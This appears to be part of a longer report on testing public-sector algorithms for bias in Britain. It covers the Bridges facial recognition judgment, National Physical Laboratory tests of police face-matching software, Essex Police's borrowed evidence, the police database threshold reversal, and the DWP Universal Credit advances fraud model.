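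Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that the cameras had caught him twice in Cardiff, in a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition the following March. Supported by the campaign group Liberty, he sought judicial review on grounds of privacy, data protection and equality. According to *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, his equality claim relied only on the positive duty and did not allege that the software discriminated. He argued that scientists had found that facial recognition could misidentify women and ethnic minority people more often, and that the force had never had due regard to this risk. To prove discrimination, he would have needed data he had no way of obtaining.

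The force had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, when the trial began. It was headed "Initial Assessment" and raised no concerns that the force thought worth investigating. The force did not write another. Bridges's lawyers argued in writing that the assessment had considered only direct discrimination. The more obvious risk was indirect discrimination, since using one threshold for everybody could produce more errors for some groups. At the hearing, the lawyers focused on the force's continuing failure to investigate.

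Bridges lost at first. In *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the Divisional Court (Lord Justice Haddon-Cave and Mr Justice Swift) found that the force had no specific reason in April 2017 to suspect that the software was less reliable for some groups. The court called the complaint that the force should have looked for such information "mere speculation". Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, had said that bias was common in facial recognition systems, but he could not say whether NeoFace had it because he had no access to NEC's training data. Under the court's approach, a force that had asked its supplier nothing was in a stronger position than one that had asked and received a worrying answer.

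### Why the appeal succeeded

The Court of Appeal said that the Divisional Court had "put the cart before the horse". A positive duty exists so that a public authority does not overlook information it ought to consider. If the authority lacks relevant material, it has a duty to acquire it, so a lack of evidence of bias did not excuse the force's failure to look for it. The judges also disagreed that a trial justified a more relaxed approach. If anything, they thought gathering this information was more important before or during a trial.

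One of the three reassurances the police offered was that an officer checked each alert, which the Divisional Court had considered an important failsafe. The appeal judges replied that the duty concerned how the force decided to use the software, so a safeguard in operating it did not make up for the missing inquiry. They added that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying strangers, which is why judges in criminal trials warn juries about identification evidence.

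An officer's check can still reduce the harm. If the software wrongly flags ten people and the officer rejects nine of the matches, the police stop one person instead of ten. But if eight of the ten are Black because the software makes more errors about Black people, nobody knows without a test whether the officer's check corrects that imbalance or adds to it.

The force also relied on a review by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, of 290 alerts from about a year of deployments. Of these, 82 were correct and 208 were false. People he classed as "white north European" made up 98 per cent of the correct alerts and 98.5 per cent of the false ones, and he concluded that he had seen no bias.

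Edgell's figures could not show this because he did not know how many people from each group had walked past the cameras. Suppose 10,000 white people and 500 Black people pass a van, and the software wrongly flags 20 white people and four Black people. White people account for 83 per cent of the false alerts, but the false positive rate is four times as high for Black people (0.8 per cent) as for white people (0.2 per cent).

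His figures for men and women had the same defect. False alerts made up 82 per cent of the alerts for women and 66 per cent of those for men. Some of the false alerts for women involved two people whose faces were so generic that they matched many others. The software might have been worse at distinguishing women, or fewer wanted women might have walked past, leaving fewer correct alerts to set against the false ones.

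The force had deleted the data on everyone who did not trigger an alert. This protected their privacy, but it also meant the force could not calculate error rates from its own records. The judges accepted that this information was impossible to obtain, but held that the software might still be biased and that somebody needed to test it. They also noted that Edgell was not a technical expert.

### The manufacturer's secrecy

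The last reassurance came from Paul Roberts, a senior manager in NEC's facial recognition business. He stated that the faces used to train the software included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but that NEC could not release the data's exact composition or sources because they were commercially sensitive. Jain answered that without these details the force could not assess whether the training data was biased.

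The judges did not decide which of them was right. They said NEC's secrecy "may be understandable" but did not enable the force to meet its own duty, which it could not legally delegate. They also pointed out that the force had obtained Roberts's statement in response to the lawsuit, not earlier to comply with the duty. They said the force had never tried to satisfy itself, "either directly or by way of independent verification", that the program did not have an unacceptable bias.

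This part of the judgment matters for any deployer that buys its software. A provider has commercial reasons to keep its training data secret, and a deployer that accepts a general assurance has little evidence to show an outsider. After *Bridges*, a public body has a legal reason to demand more evidence before it signs the contract, but the supermarket that buys a ranking program does not owe the duty and could still accept the provider's word.

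A deployer can also check for bias without the provider disclosing its training data, by running faces of known people through the finished system and counting the mistakes. This can reveal more than the training data would, because a balanced set of faces does not guarantee equal error rates. The quality of the photographs and the design of the software may also affect the results. The test requires the provider's permission and perhaps its technical help.

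### What the judges left open

The judges concluded that the force had "not done all that they reasonably could" to fulfil the duty, and they hoped that other forces would do everything reasonable to make sure their software was not biased. They did not say what test would be enough, prescribe a sample size or a measure of error, define an "unacceptable" bias, or require forces to publish their results. Because the duty to have due regard does not guarantee a result, a force need not abandon software that turns out to be biased, although someone harmed by the software could still sue for discrimination.

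The remedy was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully on equality, privacy and data protection grounds. The government's advisers nevertheless took the equality ruling seriously. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public Sector Equality Duty and bias in algorithms* (2020) described an "increasing consensus" that public bodies were legally obliged to test their algorithms for discrimination.

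### The 2023 test of the NEC system

The police obtained a proper test in March 2023, almost six years after the South Wales trial began. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had commissioned it from the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, with Home Office money. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the results for NeoFace V4, the version both forces were then using.

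The laboratory recruited its own passers-by, which solved the problem that Edgell could not. It sent 405 people, mostly acting extras and some police cadets, to walk past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. Staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge after each walk, so they knew who had passed and when. They later ran the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. None of the participants was on that list, so any alert for one of them was false. To measure correct recognition, the staff added the participants' photographs and ran the video again.

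The watchlist was deliberately far larger than any the police had used, because false alerts are rare and more comparisons produce more of them to study. The table gives the results at the initial camera settings, with about 4,000 walks for each rate. The last three columns count the people the software wrongly flagged at least once.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Asian (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) |
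|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the Black participants, 8 per cent of the Asian participants and 2 per cent of the white participants. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. At 0.64 there were no false alerts, and so no difference between groups, but the software missed 21 per cent of the people it should have recognised, compared with 6 per cent at 0.56. NEC designed the software, but the police choose the threshold. A force that lowers it to catch more suspects will also wrongly flag more innocent people, and a disproportionate number of them will be Black.

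Mansfield judged the system equitable at thresholds of 0.60 (the default) and above, partly because the differences between groups there were not statistically significant. But so few people triggered false alerts that the test could easily have missed a real difference. All six people whom the software wrongly flagged at 0.60 were Asian or Black, although white participants made 45 per cent of the walks. The test gives stronger evidence that errors are rare at 0.60 than that they affect all groups equally.

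A watchlist one-tenth as long should produce about one-tenth as many false alerts. With slightly adjusted camera settings and the threshold at 0.60, Mansfield estimated that the software would wrongly flag about one passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 photographs, typical of the Metropolitan Police, and about one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000, typical of South Wales. On the busiest test day, an estimated 38,000 people walked past the cameras in Oxford Street, so the larger list would have produced about six false alerts. At this level, a difference in false alert rates between demographic groups affects few people on any one day, but more as deployments multiply.

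With the same adjusted settings, the software recognised 89 per cent of the participants on the watchlist. The rate was lowest for Black women, at 83 per cent, but the difference fell just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

The test did not show whether the software that scanned Bridges was biased, because the laboratory examined a later and much more accurate version. It also left out the officers who review alerts, and it did not analyse people of mixed or other ethnicities as separate groups. According to Roberts, NEC typically releases a new version every year, so a force with a continuing duty cannot rely on one test indefinitely. Still, the laboratory measured the software's errors without the training data that NEC had refused to disclose.

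### Essex Police and borrowed evidence

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, four years after the *Bridges* judgment. In its equality impact assessment, the force said it would set the threshold at 0.6 or above because false positive rates were equitable across groups at that level. The figure came from the laboratory's test of NEC's software, but Essex had bought its system from the Israeli company Corsight. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reported the discrepancy in 2025, after the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained the assessment through a freedom of information request.

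Companies use different scoring scales, so a score of 0.6 on NEC's software cannot be compared with 0.6 on Corsight's. The assessment also repeated the supplier's claim that tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had found its algorithm the least biased of any. Computer Weekly could not find a supporting figure in the institute's published data. The data did show that the algorithm's false match rate was 113 times as high for the worst-affected demographic group as for the least affected, and at least 21 other algorithms had a smaller ratio. These results came from one-to-one checks, like those at a passport gate, which do not directly show how the software performs when searching a watchlist. Corsight called Computer Weekly's article misleading but did not identify any errors.

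By 16 January 2025, Essex had neither tested the system formally or in detail nor commissioned anyone else to. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham, called the assessment a "cut-and-paste exercise" and said it did not fulfil the duty. The force replied that its contract required its supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that it had scanned 1.7 million faces with only one false alert. That is good evidence that mistakes were rare, but the force did not have it when it decided to start. Its reliance on the supplier is also hard to reconcile with *Bridges*, in which the judges held that a force could not delegate the duty. No court has ruled on the Essex assessment.

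The force later produced better evidence. Its revised *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) acknowledges that a threshold is specific to the software, and records that the force had used a threshold of 55 on a scale of 1 to 100 throughout its deployments, below the 0.6 promised in the earlier document. Jennings notes that there was no nationally agreed standard for the technology and, until very recently, no nationally approved testing. These gaps help explain why the force relied on its supplier, but not why it relied on a test of another company's product.

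Researchers at Cambridge University tested the Essex system by having 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. Wilding and Booth reported the results in March 2026 in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. The software recognised about half of the people on the watchlist, and was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants than others. It misidentified only six people. Four of them were Black, although Black people made up a quarter of the sample.

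The higher rate of correct recognition raises a different problem from false alerts. A wanted Black man has no right to escape the police, but if the software more often misses wanted white men, the police will arrest Black suspects disproportionately even if it misidentifies no one. A force that tests only for false positives would not detect this disparity. The National Physical Laboratory also tested the Corsight software and found the highest recognition rate among Black men and the lowest among white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Bridges* offers little guidance on what a force should do when two competent tests support different conclusions.

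Essex paused its deployments while it reviewed the results with the supplier. It then said it had revised its policies and was confident it could resume. A duty to test should produce this kind of response, but the results appeared about 19 months after the force began scanning the public.

### Thompson and Carlo

The next court case on police facial recognition arose from a stop near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The Metropolitan Police's software had wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers asked Thompson to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy.

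In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), decided on 21 April, the High Court rejected a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy. The claimants argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to deploy the cameras and whom to look for, contrary to the rights to privacy, expression and assembly. The judges found its limits clear enough. Bridges had won on a similar argument, but the Metropolitan Police had since written detailed criteria for watchlists and locations.

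The claimants brought no challenge under the public sector equality duty. They raised the concern that the police might deploy cameras disproportionately in areas where many ethnic minority people live, but did not develop it into a separate claim. On the arguments and evidence before them, the judges were not persuaded that this concern affected the lawfulness of the policy. William Page, a legal academic writing for the media law blog Inforrm, noted that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the equality duty, and called this a missed opportunity.

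Two of the claimants' barristers had also represented Bridges, according to Big Brother Watch, so they did not overlook the argument through inexperience. They may have thought an equality claim weaker against a force that had helped to commission the 2023 test. But that test concerned the software's errors, while Thompson and Carlo were concerned about where the police send the vans. Even accurate software can burden one community more than another if the police use it mainly in that community's streets, or if that community is over-represented on the watchlist. The judgment does not decide whether the duty also requires forces to collect evidence on these choices. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

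### Who has to test

Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, argued that *Bridges* was part of a wider trend of courts placing the burden of testing on governments instead of the people affected. They compared it with two foreign cases. In *Ewert v Canada* (2018), a Métis prisoner objected to psychological tests that researchers had developed and validated mostly on non-Indigenous people. Nobody had studied whether the tests were biased against Indigenous prisoners. The Supreme Court of Canada held that long-standing concerns about such tools were enough to oblige the prison authorities to investigate, because a statute required them to take all reasonable steps to keep accurate information.

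In the other case, a Dutch court considered SyRI, a government system for detecting benefit fraud. The government would not disclose how SyRI worked, so the court could not tell whether it discriminated against migrants or poorer people. The judges counted this uncertainty against the government when they found that SyRI violated the right to private life.

In all three cases, the claimant showed a credible risk of bias without proving that the particular system was biased, and the government lost partly because it had not tested the system or would not explain it. But the courts applied different laws, and the Dutch case was about privacy, with discrimination only one consideration. Maxwell and Tomlinson acknowledged that *Bridges* does not settle what a public body must do when its software is new and there is no evidence that systems of that kind are biased.

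The trend has hardly grown in Britain since *Bridges*. *AI and Policing*, on the law blog Panopticon, observed that more than five years passed before the courts again discussed the use of AI in public decisions, and nobody in that case brought an equality duty claim. *Bridges* remains a strong precedent on the duty to investigate, but it is only one judgment, and it concerned a technology whose biases were already well known.

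The judgment also shifted less of the burden than the word "proving" in the title of Maxwell and Tomlinson's article might suggest. A public body must now make reasonable inquiries, and a claimant can win by showing that it did not. The judges did not say that a public body must prove its software fair or stop using it. Enforcement still falls largely on claimants and campaign groups, as it did under the 2000 Act. Bridges needed Liberty's backing and an appeal to establish that South Wales Police had not tested its software, and the public learned what Essex had relied on because a campaign group asked for the documents.

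## The police database search tool: bias found in 2024, published in 2025

Essex Police relied on a test of another company's software, but the Home Office commissioned a competent test of the software that every British police force uses to search old custody photographs. That test found bias. The department received the first results in March 2024 and published the report in December 2025. Between those dates, police leaders made the software stricter, then reversed the change a month later because it produced fewer suspects.

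The facial search tool is part of the Police National Database, an intelligence system that all 43 forces in England and Wales share with forces in Scotland and Northern Ireland and with national agencies. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database has had the tool since 2013, and it now uses an algorithm from the company Cognitec. Police can search about 19 million photographs of people they have detained, and they run about 25,000 searches a month.

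### Searching for a stranger

An officer using the database tool starts with a picture of one unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera or social media, and the software looks for the custody photographs most like it. Police call this retrospective, rather than live, facial recognition. The software can return a fixed number of the best matches, or only those that score above a threshold. A trained operator reviews the results and passes any likely match to the investigating officer, who is supposed to find other evidence before acting on it.

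Suppose a doorbell camera films a burglar whom the police have never arrested. Her photograph is not in the database, so the software should return nothing. If it returns a picture of another woman, whom the police arrested six years ago for something unrelated, that woman may become a suspect. The people at risk from false matches are therefore those already in the database. The person wrongly matched is usually from the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so if the software makes more mistakes with pictures of Black women, most of the people it wrongly suggests will be other Black women.

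### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the test from the National Physical Laboratory, which had earlier tested NEC's live system. The laboratory reports in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) that it reused photographs of 401 volunteers from that earlier study. It put a custody-style portrait of each volunteer into a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, again balanced by race and sex, and then searched the database using other pictures of the volunteers, including selfies and snapshots taken outdoors.

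In 3,513 searches, the volunteer's portrait was in the database. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that found it. For another 3,914 searches, the scientists left the volunteer's portrait out of the database, so any result was wrong. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one photograph scoring above the threshold.

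With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold it suggests somebody in every search, even when the person pictured is not in the database. The table shows how the results changed with the threshold. These thresholds are not comparable with NEC's.

| Threshold | True positives, everyone | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
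|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The figure for white people represents only about one false match in the whole test, so the exact ratio between the groups is not very reliable. But if the software made mistakes equally often for every group, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one test in a thousand.

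Ratios can also mislead at the lower thresholds. At 0.70, the rate of false matches for Black people was a little over four times the rate for white people, a much smaller ratio than at 0.80. But at that threshold, half of all searches with pictures of Black people returned a false match.

At 0.90 the software made no false matches, but it found the right person less often in searches for Black people (87 per cent) than for white people (91 per cent) or Asian people (98 per cent).

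### The average for Black people

The 5.5 per cent figure for Black people combines two very different rates. At the same threshold, the software returned a false match in 9.9 per cent of searches for Black women and 0.4 per cent of searches for Black men. Even allowing for the small sample, the true rate for Black women was probably between 5 and 15 per cent.

The average of the men's and women's rates depends on how many of each are in the sample. Of the laboratory's 111 Black volunteers, 60 were women, which gives an average of 5.5 per cent. But in the arrest figures that the scientists cite, about 89 per cent of the Black people arrested were men. If the volunteers had matched those figures, the average would have been about 1.4 per cent for Black people and about 5.1 per cent for Asian people. A reader would have concluded that Asian people faced the greater risk, even though the software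 would still have returned a false match in one in ten searches for Black women.

Separate results for race and for sex would not have revealed the problem either. The rate was 3.8 per cent for all women and 1.5 per cent for all men, which suggests a moderate difference between the sexes. Among Asian people the rate was higher for men than for women, though this could be due to chance. Anyone testing for bias has to report results for combinations of characteristics, with enough people in each to produce a meaningful result.

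The scientists also estimated who would appear in false matches if police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would account for about 1 per cent of searches but 9 per cent of the false top matches. For Asian men the figures would be 7 and 27 per cent, and for white men 69 and 29 per cent.

These figures do not measure how many mistakes the police make. The real database is about a hundred times the size of the test database, so each search has more chances to find a lookalike. Images from street cameras are often worse than the volunteers' photographs, and poor images can change the scores of both correct and false matches.

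### The threshold raised and restored

Signs of bias appeared before the laboratory began its work. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation based on internal police documents, Wilding and Boffey report that the Home Office tested an updated version of the tool in 2022. The new version returned seven times as many correct matches as its predecessor, but false positives were higher for women than for men and performance varied between racial groups.

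The Home Office commissioned the laboratory's test in the winter of 2023, while it was working to increase the number of searches. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that the laboratory shared its initial findings with the department in March 2024, that officials discussed the risks with policing experts, and that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024.

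Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, at which the bias was much smaller. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Its documents recorded that the higher threshold "significantly reduces the impact of bias" across race, age and gender, but had made the tool much less useful. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent.

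That is a large loss if the missing matches were correct. Out of every thousand searches, 420 that used to return a possible match would now return none, including some made in rape or murder investigations. But these percentages count possible matches, some of which are false. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct identifications by only about seven percentage points. Either many of the lost matches were false, or the poor quality of real police images made correct matches score lower than they did in the laboratory. The council could have found out by checking a sample of the lost matches against the outcome of the investigations. Without such a check, the fall in matches is weak evidence that the police were catching fewer criminals.

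The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the decision to go back "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. Pete Fussey, who once independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and doubted that it would survive legal scrutiny.

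The public sector equality duty may still have allowed the decision, because the council had evidence of the bias and recorded a reason for accepting it. A claim of indirect discrimination might be a stronger legal challenge, because the police would then have to justify the setting, and the quality of their evidence about lost leads would matter.

Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold the police were using, but the Home Office and the council refused to tell them. According to the Home Office's summary, the software at its operational setting finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches where that person is in the database. The laboratory's results reach that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that the police were using a threshold in that range. The Home Office described the bias at the operational setting as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".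 At 0.80, those circumstances included a tenth of searches for Black women who were not in the database, and at 0.75, more than a third. Without knowing the threshold, outsiders cannot tell which of these rates applies.

### Fourteen months without publication

After the reversal, use of the tool kept growing. The public still knew nothing about the laboratory's findings in 2025, when the police inspectorate, His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reported that the inspectorate wanted forces to require officers to search the available databases before closing an investigation.

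The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it in October for publication. The Home Office published it on 4 December, the day it opened a consultation on new laws for facial recognition. At the rate police were searching, they had probably run more than 400,000 searches since the department received the initial findings.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had learned of the bias only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who oversees police use of these technologies, told Wilding and Boffey that proper oversight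 depended on timely publication of research.

The secrecy affected the decision about the threshold. In October 2024, the forces that wanted more leads could complain to the council, but the regulators and the people whose photographs were in the database could not argue the other side because they did not know there was a decision to make.

### What officers' checks can correct

The Home Office and the police defended the tool mainly by saying that trained people check its results and that nobody makes a decision based solely on the software's suggestions. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the council updated its equality assessments.

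These checks prevent some mistakes. But the software picks the most similar faces from 19 million photographs, so a false match may look a lot like the person in the picture. Spotting such a false match is harder than telling two random strangers apart, and the laboratory did not test how well officers do it.

According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from database searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake. The police and crime commissioners, who hold forces to account locally, were not reassured. Preston, Lowe and colleagues described "a concerning in-built bias" in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*. DIGIT quotes their view that the absence of known harm was "more by luck than design".

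Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* gives an example of how the checks can fail. Thames Valley Police mistakenly arrested a man named Choudhury after a facial recognition system flagged him as a possible suspect and officers who looked at the images did not catch the mistake. When he complained, the force acknowledged that bias in the technology might have led to his arrest. It still rejected part of his complaint, concluding that this was not racial profiling because the officers had made their own assessment of the images.

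The government asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, summarises the inspectorate's report of November 2026. The inspectors found that officers had sometimes relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. Forces did not always record their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why. The government's question is therefore hard to answer, because investigators cannot trace the effects of unrecorded searches. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which left people who should no longer have been in the database at risk of a false match.

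The inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The comparable figure under the stricter threshold in 2024 was 14 per cent, so the police had almost certainly not gone back to that threshold for most of the year.

### The government's plan of November 2026

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a new legal framework in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It promised to make clear that police technologies must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would advise on standards and examine how forces use the technology. In extreme cases, it could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*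 (2026), the fuller response to the consultation, adds that the framework will also cover other public bodies and that the watchdog will take over the work of existing overseers.

There would be two statutory codes, one for police and one for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. The second code would cover the supermarket from the earlier examples if it scanned customers' faces to catch shoplifters, but it would not cover the program that ranks the supermarket's job applicants.

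An express duty to test would be clearer than the duty to make reasonable inquiries that the judges set out in *Bridges*. But it would not have changed much in this case, because the Home Office had already commissioned an independent test that found the problem. A duty to test would not, by itself, require a public body to disclose the result or act on it. The existing law requires public bodies to publish some information about equality each year, but it does not expressly require them to publish a particular test or to tell a regulator about it by a deadline. The duty to have due regard also does not guarantee that they will act on the results. In the November announcement, the Home Office did not mention a deadline for publishing test results or say what a force must do if a test finds bias.

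The replacement software will not fix the bias unless police forces use it at a safe threshold. In December 2025 the Home Office announced that it had bought a new algorithm "which can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". The Home Office then expected the software to be in use in 2026, but now says that forces can begin to adopt it in 2027. Cognitec's software also had a setting that produced no false matches for any group in the test, but the police wanted more leads than a strict setting gave them. The new algorithm may well find more of the right people at a safe threshold, which would make it easier for forces to choose one.

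The government intends to put the framework into a Police Reform Bill. On 17 November, Webster welcomed the plan in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but noted that the Bill had not yet gone before Parliament. He asked which safeguards would be in the Act and which only in the code, who would decide whether a particular technology was acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise. On 25 November, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened its own inquiry into police technology. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) lists possible bias in facial recognition among the reasons for it.

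## Welfare fraud models in Britain and Amsterdam: choosing what to measure

The scientists who tested the police search tool could recognise a false match because they knew who everyone in the volunteers' photographs was. An organisation that tests a fraud model rarely knows for certain who is honest, and it also has to decide which errors to count. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and the city of Amsterdam both used models to select welfare applications for checking, and both found differences between groups when they looked for bias. The DWP kept its model and promised to retrain it. Amsterdam corrected its model but abandoned it after finding a new bias in a trial on real applicants.

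### The Universal Credit advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, wait several weeks for their first payment. Anyone who cannot pay their bills in the meantime can ask for an advance, a loan that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) recovers from later payments. Fraudsters exploited the online application service. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites an estimate by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, of 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in the service's first year and a half, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

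Since May 2022 the department has used a machine learning model, trained on past cases, to estimate the probability that each new request is fraudulent. An official reviews the riskiest requests before the department pays. Officials do not see the score or know that the model selected the case, and the department mixes in some low-risk requests chosen at random. This is a sensible precaution because it keeps officials from deferring to the model.

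The department was slow to let outsiders see its bias tests. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*, the department admitted to MPs that a pilot version "did not work very well at first" and promised to publish its fairness analyses. The charity later complained in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department had published only its conclusion that the results raised no immediate concerns.

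Public Law Project then obtained the analysis, dated February 2024, through a freedom of information request. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 such requests about the department's fraud detection over seven years. The analysis was the only bias audit the department released in response. In the same year, the department refused two other people who had asked for the model's fairness analysis or equality impact assessment.

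### The 2024 analysis

The department's analysts measured how often the model referred people from different groups to an official, and how those referrals turned out. They found statistically significant disparities on both measures for all four characteristics they examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the department had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups fared worse, or whether the model flagged disabled people more or less often than others.

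The analysts had not examined race, sex, religion or sexual orientation, but the department had "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment" on these grounds because an official made every decision. An official can prevent the model's mistake from leading to a refusal, but the claimant still has to wait.

The analysts also had no threshold for when a disparity was too large. *UK benefits AI system found to show bias* (2024), a post on the personal blog jmason.ie, quotes a passage stating that there was "no established numerical or statistical benchmark" for a tolerable difference. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western refused to publish the equality impact assessment that the department had written before introducing the model. He said that publishing it would make the model less effective against fraud, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024).

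### The figures for 2024–25

Seven months later the department published detailed results for the first time, in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025). It again used two measures. The first column of figures in the table shows how likely the model was to refer a group's requests, relative to a comparison group. The second shows how likely those referrals were to be correct, meaning that the official refused the advance. A figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

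| Group | Comparison group | Referral | Correct referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

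The department considered a result good if both figures were above 1 or both were below 1. On this view, the model referred people under 35 more often because it found more fraud among their requests. The results for claimants aged 45 and over failed the test because the model referred them more often but was right less often. The figure of 49 for the oldest group is unreliable because that group made up only 0.1 per cent of the data.

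In 2024 the department had expected some disparity by age and disability because fraudsters pretend to be people who qualify for higher payments. An invented claimant is more likely to be over 25, for example, so honest claimants over 25 may look more like invented ones. This could explain why a model refers members of a group more often and why those referrals are more often correct, but it does not explain the result for people aged 55 to 65.

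The department did not publish false positive rates, which would show how often the model flagged honest people in each group. But its figures allow a rough comparison if fraud is rare in every group. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, and a larger share of the older group's referrals were wrong, so it must have flagged honest people in that group more than 2.8 times as often. If half the referrals in the younger group were correct, the ratio would be about four. Honest foreign nationals were about 2.3 times as likely as honest UK nationals to be flagged.

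The department's test can also pass a poor result. The department rated the figures for couples as good because both were below 1, but the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. If more than about a fifth of the referrals of single people were correct, honest couples were more likely to be referred than honest single people.

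Section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality, so the disparity between foreign and UK nationals matters under race discrimination law, although the department stated that nationality is not a protected characteristic. The disparity does not show how the model treats British claimants of different ethnic groups.

### Why the department kept the model

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that continuing was reasonable and proportionate. Its reasons were that:

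- an official reviewed every flagged request;
- the median delay for flagged requests that officials approved was one day;
- the model was 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random sample.

It also said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

These considerations are relevant, and the typical harm from a false alarm was small. However, a median of one day does not show how long the longest waits were, and people ask for advances because they are short of money. The department also had to weigh the harm against the benefit, which was modest. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) put the model's savings since May 2022 at £4.4 million. According to Trendall, the department's most senior official told MPs that the model had led officials to reject about 7,000 requests over three years, and that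 other controls had prevented much more fraud. The department did not say whether the savings exceeded the cost of the model.

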